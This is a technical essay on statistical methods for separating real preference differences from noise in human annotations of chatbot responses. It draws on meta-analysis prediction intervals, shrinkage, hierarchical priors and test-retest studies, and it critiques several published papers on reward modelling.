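In *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, Matrai, Koi and colleagues (2024) tested the available methods in 3,024 simulated scenarios that varied in the number of studies (from 3 to 100), study sizes, the true $\tau^2$ and the shape of the distribution of true effects. They ran 5,000 meta-analyses per scenario for most methods. They calculated each interval's coverage, the share of the true effects that lie inside it. A 95% prediction interval should have an average coverage of 95% over many meta-analyses.

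The table shows average coverage in the two scenarios the paper presents in detail, where true effects are normally distributed and I-squared averages 33% or 71%.

| Method | I-squared about 33% | I-squared about 71% |
|---|---|---|
| HTS with a t distribution | Nearly 100% with three studies, then below 95% | Nearly 100% with three studies, then a smaller drop, and close to 95% by 15 |
| HTS with a multiplier of 1.96 | Very low with few studies | Close to 95% only with many studies |
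| Ensemble method | Very low with few studies | Close to 95% only with many studies |
| Parametric bootstrap | Close to 95% | Close to 95% |

The ensemble method moves the study results towards their mean until their spread matches the estimated $\tau$, then uses percentiles of the adjusted results as the limits of the interval. If the estimated $\tau$ is zero, the interval is a single point.

Nagashima, Noma and Furukawa (2018), in *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis*, developed the parametric bootstrap for meta-analyses with few studies. HTS uses one estimate of $\tau^2$, whereas the bootstrap uses thousands of plausible values:

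1. Draw a value of $\tau^2$ from its confidence distribution, whose percentiles are the limits of its confidence intervals at every level.
2. Recalculate the weighted mean and the HKSJ standard error with this value.
3. Simulate a new true effect by adding a random normal deviation with standard deviation $\tau$ and a random error in the mean, based on a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom.
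4. Repeat this thousands of times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated effects.

The bootstrap helps most when the estimate of $\tau^2$ is zero. Suppose five annotators' averages have a mean of 30 and a sample variance of 80, which is less than the noise variance of 100. The HTS interval includes only the uncertainty in the mean and runs from 16 to 44. In the bootstrap, about 47% of the draws of $\tau^2$ are above zero, and the largest 2.5% correspond to a $\tau$ of more than 24 points. The method therefore allows for real differences that a small panel could easily have missed.

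Kronthaler and Held also found that the bootstrap's average coverage was generally close to 95%. HTS coverage was too high with three studies and too low with five to 50, unless real differences made up 90% of the variance. When they made up 30% or 60%, the coverage of individual HTS intervals often clustered near two values, 95% and 50%. Matrai and colleagues saw a similar pattern and traced the low values to $\tau^2$ estimates of zero.

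Noma and Schwarzer's newer method draws $\tau^2$ in the same way but draws the mean from a normal distribution that depends on the drawn $\tau^2$. For the five annotators, this gives an interval from about −21 to 81. In their simulations, the method's coverage was generally at least as high as the bootstrap's, and its intervals were usually slightly wider.

Prediction intervals that cover 95% of true effects on average can individually cover more or much less. Matrai and colleagues found that, with five studies, 60% to 70% of bootstrap intervals covered more than 99% of true effects. A few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to about 95%, but very few covered close to 95%. A developer with one panel of five will therefore usually get an interval that is too wide and occasionally one that is far too narrow, and won't be able to tell which.

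A tolerance interval offers a stronger guarantee. It covers at least a chosen share of true positions with a chosen level of confidence, such as at least 95% of people in 95% of panels. But with five annotators, the interval is very wide. Even if the developer knew their true positions exactly, with a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 14.6, it would run from −44 to 104.

The 2026 journal version of *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises against reporting a prediction interval with fewer than 15 studies, or fewer than 30 when I-squared is below 50%. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have far fewer annotators per item than either minimum, but a developer could recruit 30 people for a few important items.

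### Cochrane's rule for degrees of freedom

Many medical reviewers use RevMan, Cochrane's software for meta-analysis. It used to offer only the DerSimonian-Laird estimator with a Wald interval. According to Cochrane's *Assessing new methods*, an update announced in January 2025 added REML, HKSJ, Q-profile intervals for $\tau^2$ and prediction intervals.

Veroniki and McKenzie explain that RevMan's multiplier for the prediction interval now depends on which confidence interval method the reviewer chooses. It comes from a t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom for HKSJ and is 1.96 for Wald. Cochrane recommends HKSJ when the estimated $\tau^2$ is above zero and there are more than two studies, and Wald otherwise, but Wald is still the default. In the five-annotator example, the prediction interval is −16 to 76 with the recommended HKSJ method and −3 to 63 with the Wald default.

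Veroniki and McKenzie justify linking the two choices by noting that the confidence and prediction intervals are identical when the estimated $\tau^2$ is zero. They should be, because people who don't differ all share the average position. However, a small panel often gives an estimate of zero even when people differ. If this happens with five annotators when $\tau$ and the standard error of each annotator's average are both 10 points, the recommended prediction interval extends only 8.8 points on each side of the estimated average and covers at most 62% of people's true positions. For small panels, the bootstrap is a safer choice than Cochrane's rule.

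### When opinion splits into two camps

Matrai and colleagues also simulated true effects that formed two groups, using a mixture of two normal distributions. The average and median coverage of the prediction intervals were very similar to those for a single normal distribution. But an interval can cover the right share of people and still describe what they want poorly.

Suppose 60% of people have a true position of 50 and the other 40% have a true position of −50. The mean is 10 and $\tau$ is 49, so a prediction interval based on a normal distribution runs from −86 to the top of the scale. The interval covers everyone, but it is centred on a mild preference for A that nobody has, and a developer couldn't tell from it that there are two groups with firm, opposite preferences instead of a broad range of opinion.

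A prediction interval can exclude an entire minority. If 95% of people are at 40 and 5% are at −60, the mean is 35 and $\tau$ is about 22. The normal 95% prediction interval runs from −8 to 78. It covers exactly 95% of people, as it should, but the 5% it excludes are the whole minority. With more annotators, we would estimate this interval more precisely, but it would still exclude the minority. With five annotators, there is a 77% chance that the panel includes nobody from the minority.

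Calculating the interval differently doesn't solve this. Kronthaler and Held propose predictive distributions that can be lopsided but still have only one peak. Higgins and colleagues discuss mixture models, which can represent separate groups, but warn that a small or moderate number of studies provides little information about such flexible shapes. A distribution-free bound assumes no shape but is very wide. At least 95% of any population lies within 4.47 standard deviations of its mean, which gives a range from −35 to 95 for a mean of 30 and a $\tau$ of 14.6.

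If a developer suspects that people fall into two camps, it is better to recruit more people, have each of them judge the item several times, and plot each person's average. Two firm camps should appear as separate clusters if there are enough repeats, though noise can blur the clusters when there are only a few.

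## Does pooling many items make up for few annotators?

Averaging over thousands of items gives a precise estimate of how much people differ on a typical item, even with three annotators per item, but it doesn't show whether they differ on any particular item. To judge that, the developer has to combine the few answers on the item with the estimate from the other items, and with three annotators the result depends mostly on the other items.

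### What an average over 10,000 items can show

Suppose scores are normally distributed and the developer knows the within-annotator variance $v$. Each item's untruncated estimate of the between-annotator variance $\tau^2$ is then correct on average, but with three annotators its standard error is $\tau^2 + v$. If $\tau^2$ and $v$ are both 1, the standard error is 2, twice the true $\tau^2$.

If different people judge each item, the errors on different items are independent and largely cancel in the average. The standard error of an average over 10,000 items is a hundredth of the standard error for one item, or 0.02 in this example. The developer would know the average $\tau^2$ to within a few percent, even though each of the 10,000 estimates is almost useless by itself.

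However, the developer has to keep the negative estimates, because truncating them at zero creates an upward bias that averaging doesn't remove. Here that bias is about ten times the standard error.

For votes, the estimate is half the gap between test-retest and inter-annotator agreement, and it doesn't require normal distributions. An item needs at least two annotators who each vote on it twice, and pooling items doesn't help if each annotator votes only once. Each item's estimate lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the average over 10,000 items has a standard error of at most 0.005.

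A developer can also average each kind of prompt separately. In the example above, the averages for 500 requests for medical advice and 500 requests for poems would each have a standard error of about 0.09. A difference of 0.5 between the two averages would be clear evidence that people's preferences vary more for one kind of prompt than the other.

### Errors that all the items share

Averaging only removes errors that differ from item to item. If annotators remember their earlier answers and the developer therefore uses a $v$ of 0.9 when the true value is 1, the average $\tau^2$ will be 0.1 too high no matter how many items are pooled.

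Using the same few annotators for every item causes a similar problem. Suppose half of $\tau^2$ comes from general habits, such as giving high ratings, and the other half from people's reactions to particular items. If the same three people rate all 10,000 items, the developer learns a lot about their reactions but still has only three people's general habits to compare. The standard error of the average $\tau^2$ stays at about 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. To learn how much people differ, a developer needs many different people as well as many items.

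Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) measured how reusing the same raters across items affects comparisons of two AI models in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real human ratings and corrupted some of one simulated model's answers, so that a statistical test should find it worse. One of their datasets was DICES, in which all 123 raters judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy was 0.019 when the simulation drew raters separately for each conversation and 0.045 when it used the same raters throughout.

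The effect was larger in a dataset of social media comments, where the same people had rated batches of 20 comments. Keeping the batches together raised the number of ratings needed for a significant difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Pandita and colleagues note that standard practice is to collect three to five ratings per item, and that the lack of lasting rater identifiers makes this kind of correction impossible.

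### How much one item's own estimate should count

Suppose three annotators give an estimated $\tau^2$ of 4 for one item, while the average over all items is 1. People may differ unusually widely on this item, or the three annotators may just happen to be far apart. The usual compromise is shrinkage, which moves the item's estimate towards the overall average:

$$\text{shrunken estimate} = \text{average} + B \times (\text{own estimate} - \text{average})$$

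The weight $B$ depends on how much $\tau^2$ really varies across items compared with the error in each estimate:

$$B = \frac{\text{variance of } \tau^2 \text{ across items}}{\text{variance of } \tau^2 \text{ across items} + \text{average error variance}}$$

This has the same form as estimating one annotator's true position from a noisy average, but with an item in place of the annotator.

Suppose $v$ is 1 for every item and $\tau^2$ varies across items with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. The error variance for an item with $n$ annotators is $2(\tau^2+v)^2/(n-1)$. Since $\tau^2+v$ has mean 2 and variance 1, its square averages 5, and the average error variance is $10/(n-1)$. With three annotators this is 5, so $B$ is $1/(1+5)$, or about 17%.

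| Annotators | Weight on the item's own estimate | Typical error of the own estimate | Typical error after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17% | 2.24 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.58 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 47% | 1.05 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 91% | 0.32 | 0.30 |

A developer who ignored the three annotators and used the overall average for every item would have a typical error (root mean squared error) of 1.00. Shrinkage is much more accurate than the item's own estimate, but nearly all of the improvement comes from the other 9,999 items.

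The item with an estimate of 4 gets a shrunken estimate of 1.5. Even if three annotators gave identical averages, which would make their own estimate −1, the shrunken estimate would be 0.67, two thirds of the average estimate.

The shrunken estimate also leaves considerable uncertainty about an individual item. If $\tau^2$ follows an exponential distribution across items, it is above 2 for about 14% of them. For an item with an estimate of 4 from three annotators, the probability that $\tau^2$ is above 2 rises only to about 27%. With ten annotators, the same estimate would raise it to about 64%.

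A developer can estimate the variance of $\tau^2$ from the data by a second subtraction. With three annotators, the 10,000 separate estimates would have a variance of about 6, and subtracting the 5 due to error leaves 1 for real variation between items. But the figure of 5 depends on the scores being normally distributed. If the population is divided evenly into two camps and the scores have no noise, the sample variance of three people's scores has only a third of the variance that the normal formula predicts. The developer would then subtract too much and conclude that $\tau^2$ hardly varies between items.

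### Putting a distribution on tau-squared

A hierarchical model does these calculations together. It treats the items' values of $\tau^2$ as draws from a common distribution, as the random-effects model treats annotators' positions. Medical statisticians use such models for meta-analyses with few studies.

Röver, Sturtz and colleagues (2022), in *Summarizing empirical information on between-study heterogeneity for Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis*, describe a simple version. In terms of annotators and items, it has three levels:

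1. Annotator $j$'s average on item $i$ is normal, with mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\tau_i^2 + v_{ij}$.
2. Each item's $\tau_i$ comes from a half-normal distribution, which is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero. It has a scale $s$ that is the same for all items.
3. The scale $s$ is unknown, and the model learns it from all the items together.

Röver and colleagues fitted this model to 40 German meta-analyses with only 131 studies in total, about three each. They estimated $s$ at 0.22 on the log-odds scale. For a new meta-analysis, they predicted that $\tau$ would have a median of 0.14 and be below 0.46 with 95% probability. They warned against treating the 40 separate estimates of $\tau$ as the distribution of $\tau$. In the example with three annotators, five sixths of the variance in such a set of estimates would be estimation error.

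The fitted distribution can then serve as a prior, which describes how plausible different values of $\tau$ are before anyone looks at the new data. Turner, Jackson and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive distributions for between-study heterogeneity and simple methods for their application*, used 14,886 Cochrane meta-analyses to derive 80 priors for $\tau^2$, one for each combination of 16 types of outcome, such as death or pain, and five types of treatment comparison. Rhodes, Turner and Higgins (2015), in *Predictive distributions were developed for the extent of heterogeneity in meta-analyses*, similarly derived priors from 6,492 meta-analyses of continuous outcomes, which are more like ratings.

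For reward data, a model of the same kind could predict $\tau^2$ from features of the prompt and the two responses:

$$\ln \tau_i^2 = b_0 + b_1 x_{i1} + b_2 x_{i2} + \dots + e_i$$

The features $x$ might include whether the prompt asks for an opinion and how much the responses differ in length. The last term, $e_i$, lets items with the same features have different values of $\tau^2$. Turner and colleagues also include a term shared by all meta-analyses that compare the same two treatments. A developer could include a similar term shared by all pairs of responses to the same prompt.

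Good features can reduce error more than adding a few annotators would. If they explained half the variance of $\tau^2$ in the shrinkage example, the typical error with three annotators would fall from 0.91 to about 0.67. Without the features, reaching that error would take about 13 annotators. But the item's own answers would then get less weight, about 9% instead of 17%. The estimate would mainly describe items with similar features, so it could easily miss an ordinary-looking prompt that divides people.

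Priors from large collections can still be very wide. For a new medical meta-analysis of any type, *Implementing informative priors for heterogeneity in meta‐analysis using meta‐regression and pseudo data* gives a median $\tau^2$ of 0.09 and a 95% range from 0.02 to 1.79. At the lower end, odds ratios would mostly lie within a factor of 1.3 of the average, and at the upper end within a factor of 14. A developer couldn't use these numbers directly anyway, since differences between trials aren't evidence about differences in taste.

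If there is no suitable collection to learn from, an analyst can use a weakly informative prior, which only rules out extreme values. According to *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter* (2020), there is no consensus on how to set one, but an informative prior does no harm when there are many studies. One option in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package* (2017) is the uniform shrinkage prior. When all annotators have the same $v$, this prior is uniform over $\tau^2/(\tau^2+v)$, the quantity that I-squared estimates.

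For the five annotators whose averages are 10, 20, 25, 40 and 55, the uniform shrinkage prior gives a 95% interval for $\tau$ of about 3 to 31 points. The Q-profile interval, which uses no prior, runs from 3.5 to 50. The prior lowers the upper limit a lot because five annotators provide little evidence against a very large $\tau$. A different prior could give a noticeably different limit from the same ratings.

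### Reward models that use disagreement

Reward models also pool information across items, since they learn from thousands of prompts what people tend to prefer. Several use disagreement in training, but most don't separate differences between people from noise in their judgements.

An early example is *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had a single preference label for each training item and wanted to know how divided a larger group would be. They asked a language model, Llama-3 70B, to judge each item ten times and calculated a margin from the number of judgements $k$ in favour of A:

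$$m = \frac{|k - 5|}{5}$$

The margin is 1 for a 10–0 split, 0.6 for 8–2 and 0 for 5–5. In training, they subtracted the margin from the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses before calculating the Bradley-Terry loss. The reward model then needs a larger gap to reach the same loss on an item that seems unanimous than on one that seems contested.

To test the method, three annotators guessed how ten people would divide on each of 150 items. For the 106 prompts with more than one correct answer, the margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and these guesses from 0.57 to 0.63. For prompts with a single correct answer, the correlation stayed at 0.80. The correlation fell for two of the six source datasets, but each dataset contributed only 25 items.

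Padmakumar and colleagues used random sampling to imitate the variety of a group, but ten answers from one model to the same question are closer to repeated judgements by one annotator. If Llama chooses A six times in ten, the split measures Llama's uncertainty. The split may still predict which items people disagree about, since comparisons that are hard for Llama may also be hard for people. The guesses in the test don't separate sampling noise from real preference differences either, because they only concern how many people would choose each response.

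Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model differences in annotators' reliability. They use a Bradley-Terry model in which the reward gap is multiplied by a parameter, $\beta$, which they call the annotator's rationality and predict from the annotator's background. They fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. Estimated rationality was higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline age group, and higher for people somewhat familiar with language models.

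These results don't show that the older participants judged more carefully. Suppose that 90% of one age group and 60% of another prefer A, and that each person would always give the same answer. With a reward gap of 1, the model's $\beta$ would be 2.2 for the first group and 0.41 for the second. The second group would seem much less rational only because its members disagree with one another more. If most of a group preferred B, its $\beta$ would be negative, which the paper describes as non-expert or even adversarial behaviour.

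The confidence intervals for these effects are very narrow. For the 55–64 age group, the interval is 0.277 to 0.289. The theory behind them assumes that comparisons are independent, but each participant made about 28 on average. If one person's choices resemble each other, the intervals are too narrow, for the same reason that p-values are too low when researchers ignore which rater gave which answer.

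The paper also gives confidence intervals for the rewards. For two film reviews with estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, the interval for the difference runs from −1.14 to 1.18, so the comparison counts as a tie. To avoid overconfident choices, the researchers picked responses by the lower limit of the confidence interval instead of the estimated reward, and a separate reward model scored those responses higher in 17 of 20 comparisons. But these intervals describe uncertainty about one shared reward. A prediction interval for a new user would also have to include differences in what people want.

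Of the approaches that Liu and colleagues review in their 2026 survey, personalised reward models come closest to separating real preference differences from sampling noise. One version uses a person's characteristics to predict how much weight they give each feature of a response. Because it allows only a few independent patterns of taste, it can learn each one from many people, but it still treats any firm preference outside those patterns as noise. The model with quality thresholds, or anchors, estimates only the total spread.

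The survey also discusses whether a reward model should estimate an average preference, a subgroup's preference, an individual's preference, or a compromise that protects minorities. Modelling reliability alone leaves the average preference as the only option.

### More items, more annotators or more repeats?

The best way to divide a labelling budget depends on whether the developer wants the average $\tau^2$ or an estimate for each item. The next table compares ways of dividing 12,000 ratings. A single rating has a noise variance of 1, which the developer estimates from the repeats, and $\tau^2$ again has a mean and standard deviation of 1 across items. Each item has a different set of annotators, with no overlap.

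| Items | Annotators per item | Ratings from each | Standard error of the average $\tau^2$ | Typical error for one item, before shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2 | 2 | 0.051 | 2.60 |
| 2,000 | 3 | 2 | 0.047 | 1.85 |
| 1,200 | 5 | 2 | 0.048 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 4 | 0.060 | 1.61 |
| 600 | 10 | 2 | 0.054 | 0.88 |
| 60 | 100 | 2 | 0.134 | 0.27 |

For estimating the average over all items, three to five annotators with two ratings each work best. Using a hundred annotators per item would limit the developer to 60 items, a small sample of everything people might ask a chatbot, so the standard error would be almost three times as large. A hundred annotators are far better for reaching a verdict on each item, though only for those 60. Going from two ratings per person to four isn't worthwhile for either purpose. With the same 12 ratings per item, six people rating twice would give the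 developer more information than three people rating four times.

Most published studies of the trade-off concern other goals, and their recommendations vary with the goal. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) predicts how a panel will label emotions in conversations. In two of its three datasets, the first additional vote on an item reduced the prediction error by about 0.58 nats (a logarithmic measure of error), and the second by only about 0.2. In all 15 budget settings, spreading a fixed budget over more items worked better for broad coverage than concentrating it on fewer.

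Comparing two AI models can require many more answers per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, simulated ratings in which every item had its own mean and spread. More answers per item help most when the researcher measures how far each model's average answer is from the human average. Even with 1,000 items, this measure needed at least 25 raters per item for a significant result. If the researcher only counts which model is closer on each item, more items help most, because small errors in the human average often don't change which one is closer.

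*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough for at least one measure in every dataset, but the smallest sufficient set of ratings almost always had more than ten per item. Both studies treat the answers on an item as anonymous draws from one distribution, so the spread of answers on each item includes noise as well as differences between people.

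Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, tested a task closer to finding contested items. The data have 100 judgements per item on whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on about ten judgements per item matched the overall distribution of answers almost as well as those trained on all 100, but learning which items people disagree about took 20 to 50 judgements per item. In the shrinkage example, an item's own estimate would get a weight of 66% with 20 annotators and 83% with 50. The experiment kept the items fixed while adding annotators, so it doesn't show whether more items could have made up for fewer judgements on each.

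A developer can also direct labels to particular items. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests using interactions between item features and annotator characteristics to choose which sets of items need more labels. Liu and colleagues describe active learning methods that choose the next comparison by how much it should improve the reward model. Other things being equal, these methods favour comparisons with predicted probabilities near 50–50, since an almost certain answer adds little information.

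Some methods choose the annotator as well, favoring people with a high reliability parameter. If the model treats real disagreement as unreliability, these methods would send more work to people who share the majority's taste, and the developer would collect even less evidence about the minority.

Choosing items by their own estimates has a different drawback, because the items with the highest estimates from three annotators are mostly those where the three happened to be far apart. New annotators would usually disagree less on these items, as the drop from 4 to 1.5 in the shrinkage example suggests. If the developer combines the new answers with the old ones, chance disagreement from the first round will still inflate the average $\tau^2$ of the chosen items, so it is safer to calculate that average from the second round alone.

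## How much annotator disagreement is noise, and is the rest preference?

The most direct retest of chatbot comparisons implies that at least 64% of the disagreement is noise, though the margin of error is wide. In a larger study of moral choices, the estimate was a little under half. The rest is stable disagreement, which may come from differences in what people want or from annotators consistently reading the instructions differently.

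### How often do people repeat their own choice?

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when their first preference was strong (73.9%) than when it was slight (58.6%), as we'd expect, but the difference has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so it could be chance.

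Test-retest agreement by itself limits how much of the disagreement can be real. If $a$ is test-retest agreement and $b$ is the agreement between different people, the real share is

$$\frac{a-b}{1-b} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

With two options, $b$ can't be lower than one half, because even an evenly divided population agrees half the time. The denominator $1-b$ is therefore at most one half, which gives

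$$\text{real share} \le 2a - 1$$

For $a = 0.68$, the share of disagreement that is real is capped at 36%, and reaching that cap would require an even split on every pair. *DMoERM* (2024) gives consistency rates of 60% to 75% for human preference labels, which suggests a lower share. If strangers agreed on 60% of these pairs, the real share would be 20%, and if they agreed on 68%, it would be zero. Their actual agreement rate is unknown because each participant judged answers to their own ChatGPT queries, so no pair had a second judge.

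Given sampling error alone, the cap could be anywhere from about 15% to 57%. The range should be wider if some of the ten people are more consistent than others, because each contributed seven or eight comparisons.

The rating scale also adds uncertainty, because participants could answer "about the same" and a tie on the second occasion counted as a failure to repeat the choice. If all 24 failures were ties, and a forced choice would have split them evenly, test-retest agreement would be 84% and the cap 68%. On the other hand, two features of the design probably made people look more consistent than usual. All 75 comparisons had a clear first choice, whereas 18% of the judgements in the main dataset were ties. A language model had also selected the pairs whose responses differed most in substance, which may have made them easier to judge.

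The researchers also use the retest as a benchmark for their reward model, which predicts 72.8% of clear preferences. They describe this as approaching the 73.9% test-retest agreement, but a perfect model could score higher than 73.9%. If everyone were equally unsure about every pair, 73.9% self-agreement would mean that each person picks their favoured response about 85% of the time, and a perfect model would be right equally often. Its accuracy would be limited to 73.9% only if people were completely certain about some pairs and chose at random on the rest.

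### Studies that measured both kinds of agreement

To estimate the real share instead of a cap, we need to know how often different people agree on the same items. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) has unusually good data of this kind, though on moral choices. Participants decided which of two patients should get the only available kidney, given facts such as the years of life each would gain and how long each had waited. In the second of two studies, 82 people completed up to ten sessions of 60 scenarios over two weeks. Six scenarios appeared twice in every session, so one person could answer each one up to 20 times. The researchers swapped the patients' positions and reordered the facts to make the repeats harder to notice.

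They report "stability", the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. It was 86% to 88% for the three controversial scenarios. Test-retest agreement is lower. Someone who picks patient A 86% of the time gives the same answer on two random occasions only 76% of the time. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to convert one measure into the other. The last two columns of the table assume 20 answers per person.

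| Share choosing the more popular patient | Stability | Test-retest agreement | Real share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | 86.4% | 80% | 59% |
| 63% | 85.8% | 79% | 54% |
| 72% | 87.9% | 82% | 56% |

Not everyone completed every session. If people had answered only ten times each, the real shares would be 51% to 57%. So slightly more than half of the disagreement came from differences between people that lasted at least two weeks.

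In the three uncontroversial scenarios, by contrast, more than 99% of answers favoured the same patient, and the few dissenting answers were no more stable than random slips would be. A lone dissent on a near-unanimous item is therefore weak evidence of a minority view, but a dissent on a contested item has a fair chance of reflecting one.

Boerstler and colleagues found that people changed their answers more often in scenarios they found difficult and took longer to answer. This suggests that chatbot comparisons could be noisier than the kidney scenarios. The kidney scenarios list five facts about each patient, while an annotator comparing chatbot responses may have to read several hundred words, check them for errors and decide what matters.

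The repeated similarity ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* look more stable, though judging similarity is a different task from choosing the better response. Eight annotators each rated three pairs a second time, at least 12 items later. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning.

These figures give a minimum for the share of disagreement that is real. For overall similarity, eight of the 24 repeated ratings moved by one point, so the average squared change was 0.33. Two different annotators were at least two points apart in 22% of comparisons, so their average squared difference was at least 0.22 × 4, or 0.88. Noise therefore explains at most 38% of the disagreement, and lasting differences explain at least 62%. This is a rough estimate because there were only 24 repeats, and memory may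 have made them more consistent, since they came in the same session. The lasting differences also include general habits, such as rating everything as similar.

### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets: PRISM, in which people score chatbot responses during their own conversations, and PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are. Neither dataset was designed to retest people, so they used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points on a roughly 100-point scale.

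By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs, and the typical PluriHarms annotator on 37%.

These rates don't measure noise alone, because most of the pairs weren't true repeats. Of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, 135 had identical prompts but only 65 had identical responses, and annotators can reasonably give different responses different scores. A robustness check in the same paper covers far more PRISM pairs, up to 60,557. The inconsistent share stays between 54% and 55% whether the prompts are only loosely similar or exactly the same. If small changes in the prompt caused the inconsistency, the share should fall as the prompts become identical. Differences between the responses are a likelier explanation for most of the inconsistency.

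The PluriHarms pairs have a similar problem. There were only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers judged that in four of them the two prompts differed in a way that should affect the rating. In a pair about cruelty to a cat, for example, one prompt was more graphic than the other. In about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the prompt that the researchers considered worse got a rating more than 15 points higher, as it should have.

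The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent give a better idea of the noise. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. The rate was 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. But annotators on average rated one reactor prompt 15 points higher than the other. Noise in each person's judgement wouldn't move everyone in the same direction, so part of the difference between those ratings was a shared reaction to the wording.

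PRISM does contain some exact repeats. After requiring the same prompt, response and model, Ghafouri and colleagues had 44 cases, with scores that differed by 35 points on average. They sorted them by reading the content:

| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | A correct answer about burying a geocache, scored 89 and 15 |
| A preference formed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
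| A mistake in doing the task | 4 | A response that only repeated the prompt, scored 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

The researchers selected all 44 cases because the scores differed by at least 15 points. The paper doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores, so we can't calculate how often people change their answers. If the 44 came from 60 exact repeats, PRISM's annotators would be very unreliable, but if they came from 2,000, the annotators would be very consistent. The sorting is also partly circular, because all 18 cases involving greetings and other small talk count as "no real preference", and the researchers used the type of content to categorize the cases.

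### Are inconsistent annotators more lenient?

The claim that matters most for safety is that inconsistency biases harm ratings. For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated a ratio for each annotator and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance in random groups of the person's ratings}}$$

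A ratio near 1 means that the theme does not help predict how the person will rate a prompt. Annotators with higher ratios tended to give lower harm ratings (correlation −0.65), and the 13-point gap between the more and less consistent halves reflects this.

The limits of the scale could explain some of this, because someone who rates most harmful prompts near 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the person's own variance partly corrects for this, but the ratio can still be higher for a lenient person who rates consistently.

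Suppose half the prompts are harmless and the other half belong to harm themes. A strict annotator gives 100 to everything in the harm themes and 0 to the rest. A lenient annotator gives 100 only to the worse half of each harm theme and 0 to the rest. Each would repeat their own ratings next week. The strict annotator averages 50 and has a ratio of 0, because their ratings never vary within a theme. The lenient one averages 25, with a variance of 2,500 within themes and about 1,875 in random groups. Under the paper's interpretation, the resulting ratio of 1.33 means greater instability than random grouping produces.

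So the correlation could arise without any noise. In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes account for about half the variance in the ratio and differences between annotators for only about a ninth, as we'd expect if the ratio mainly measures how varied the prompts in a theme are. Age, education, politics and personality hardly predicted the ratio either. There could still be a real link between carelessness and leniency, but testing for one would require the same people to rate the same prompts twice.

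The headline figure, that removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts, also seems too high. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly draws five annotators and takes their majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators, instead of from everyone, changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so removing inconsistent annotators changed about 11% of verdicts. The published 18.6% is very close to the sum of the two counts, 28 out of 150. The paper doesn't report how many verdicts would change if a random half of the annotators were removed, so some of the 17 changes may be unrelated to consistency.

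Ghafouri and colleagues recommend having each annotator label 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, the 500 extra labels add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats for judging one annotator. But if an annotator's true test-retest agreement is 80%, an estimate from 20 yes-or-no repeats has a standard error of 9 percentage points. That is too imprecise to rank individuals, though averaging over many annotators would give a good estimate of the noise.

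### When a stable answer isn't a preference

Annotators who never change their answers may still disagree only because they read "helpful" differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that consistency checks can't detect this. The random-effects model includes it in the between-annotator variance, $\tau^2$, just as it would a difference in taste. A developer may therefore build personalised chatbots when a clearer definition of "helpful" in the instructions would have resolved the disagreement.

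Monitoring annotators through repeats also misses consistent errors, such as misreading the instructions the same way every time. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) proposes having annotators label some comparisons twice and tying their contract to how often they agree with themselves. This is fairer than checking them against an expert, because it doesn't penalise a careful person with unusual taste. But paying people to repeat themselves gives them a reason to memorise their answers.

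Patterns across items also don't show whether annotators disagree because of their preferences. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) splits the variance in human labels into several sources. It finds that certain pairs of annotators consistently agree or disagree with each other, and concludes that the disagreement in its case study is systematic. That is good evidence that the disagreement isn't pure noise, but annotators who interpret the instructions the same way would also agree consistently.

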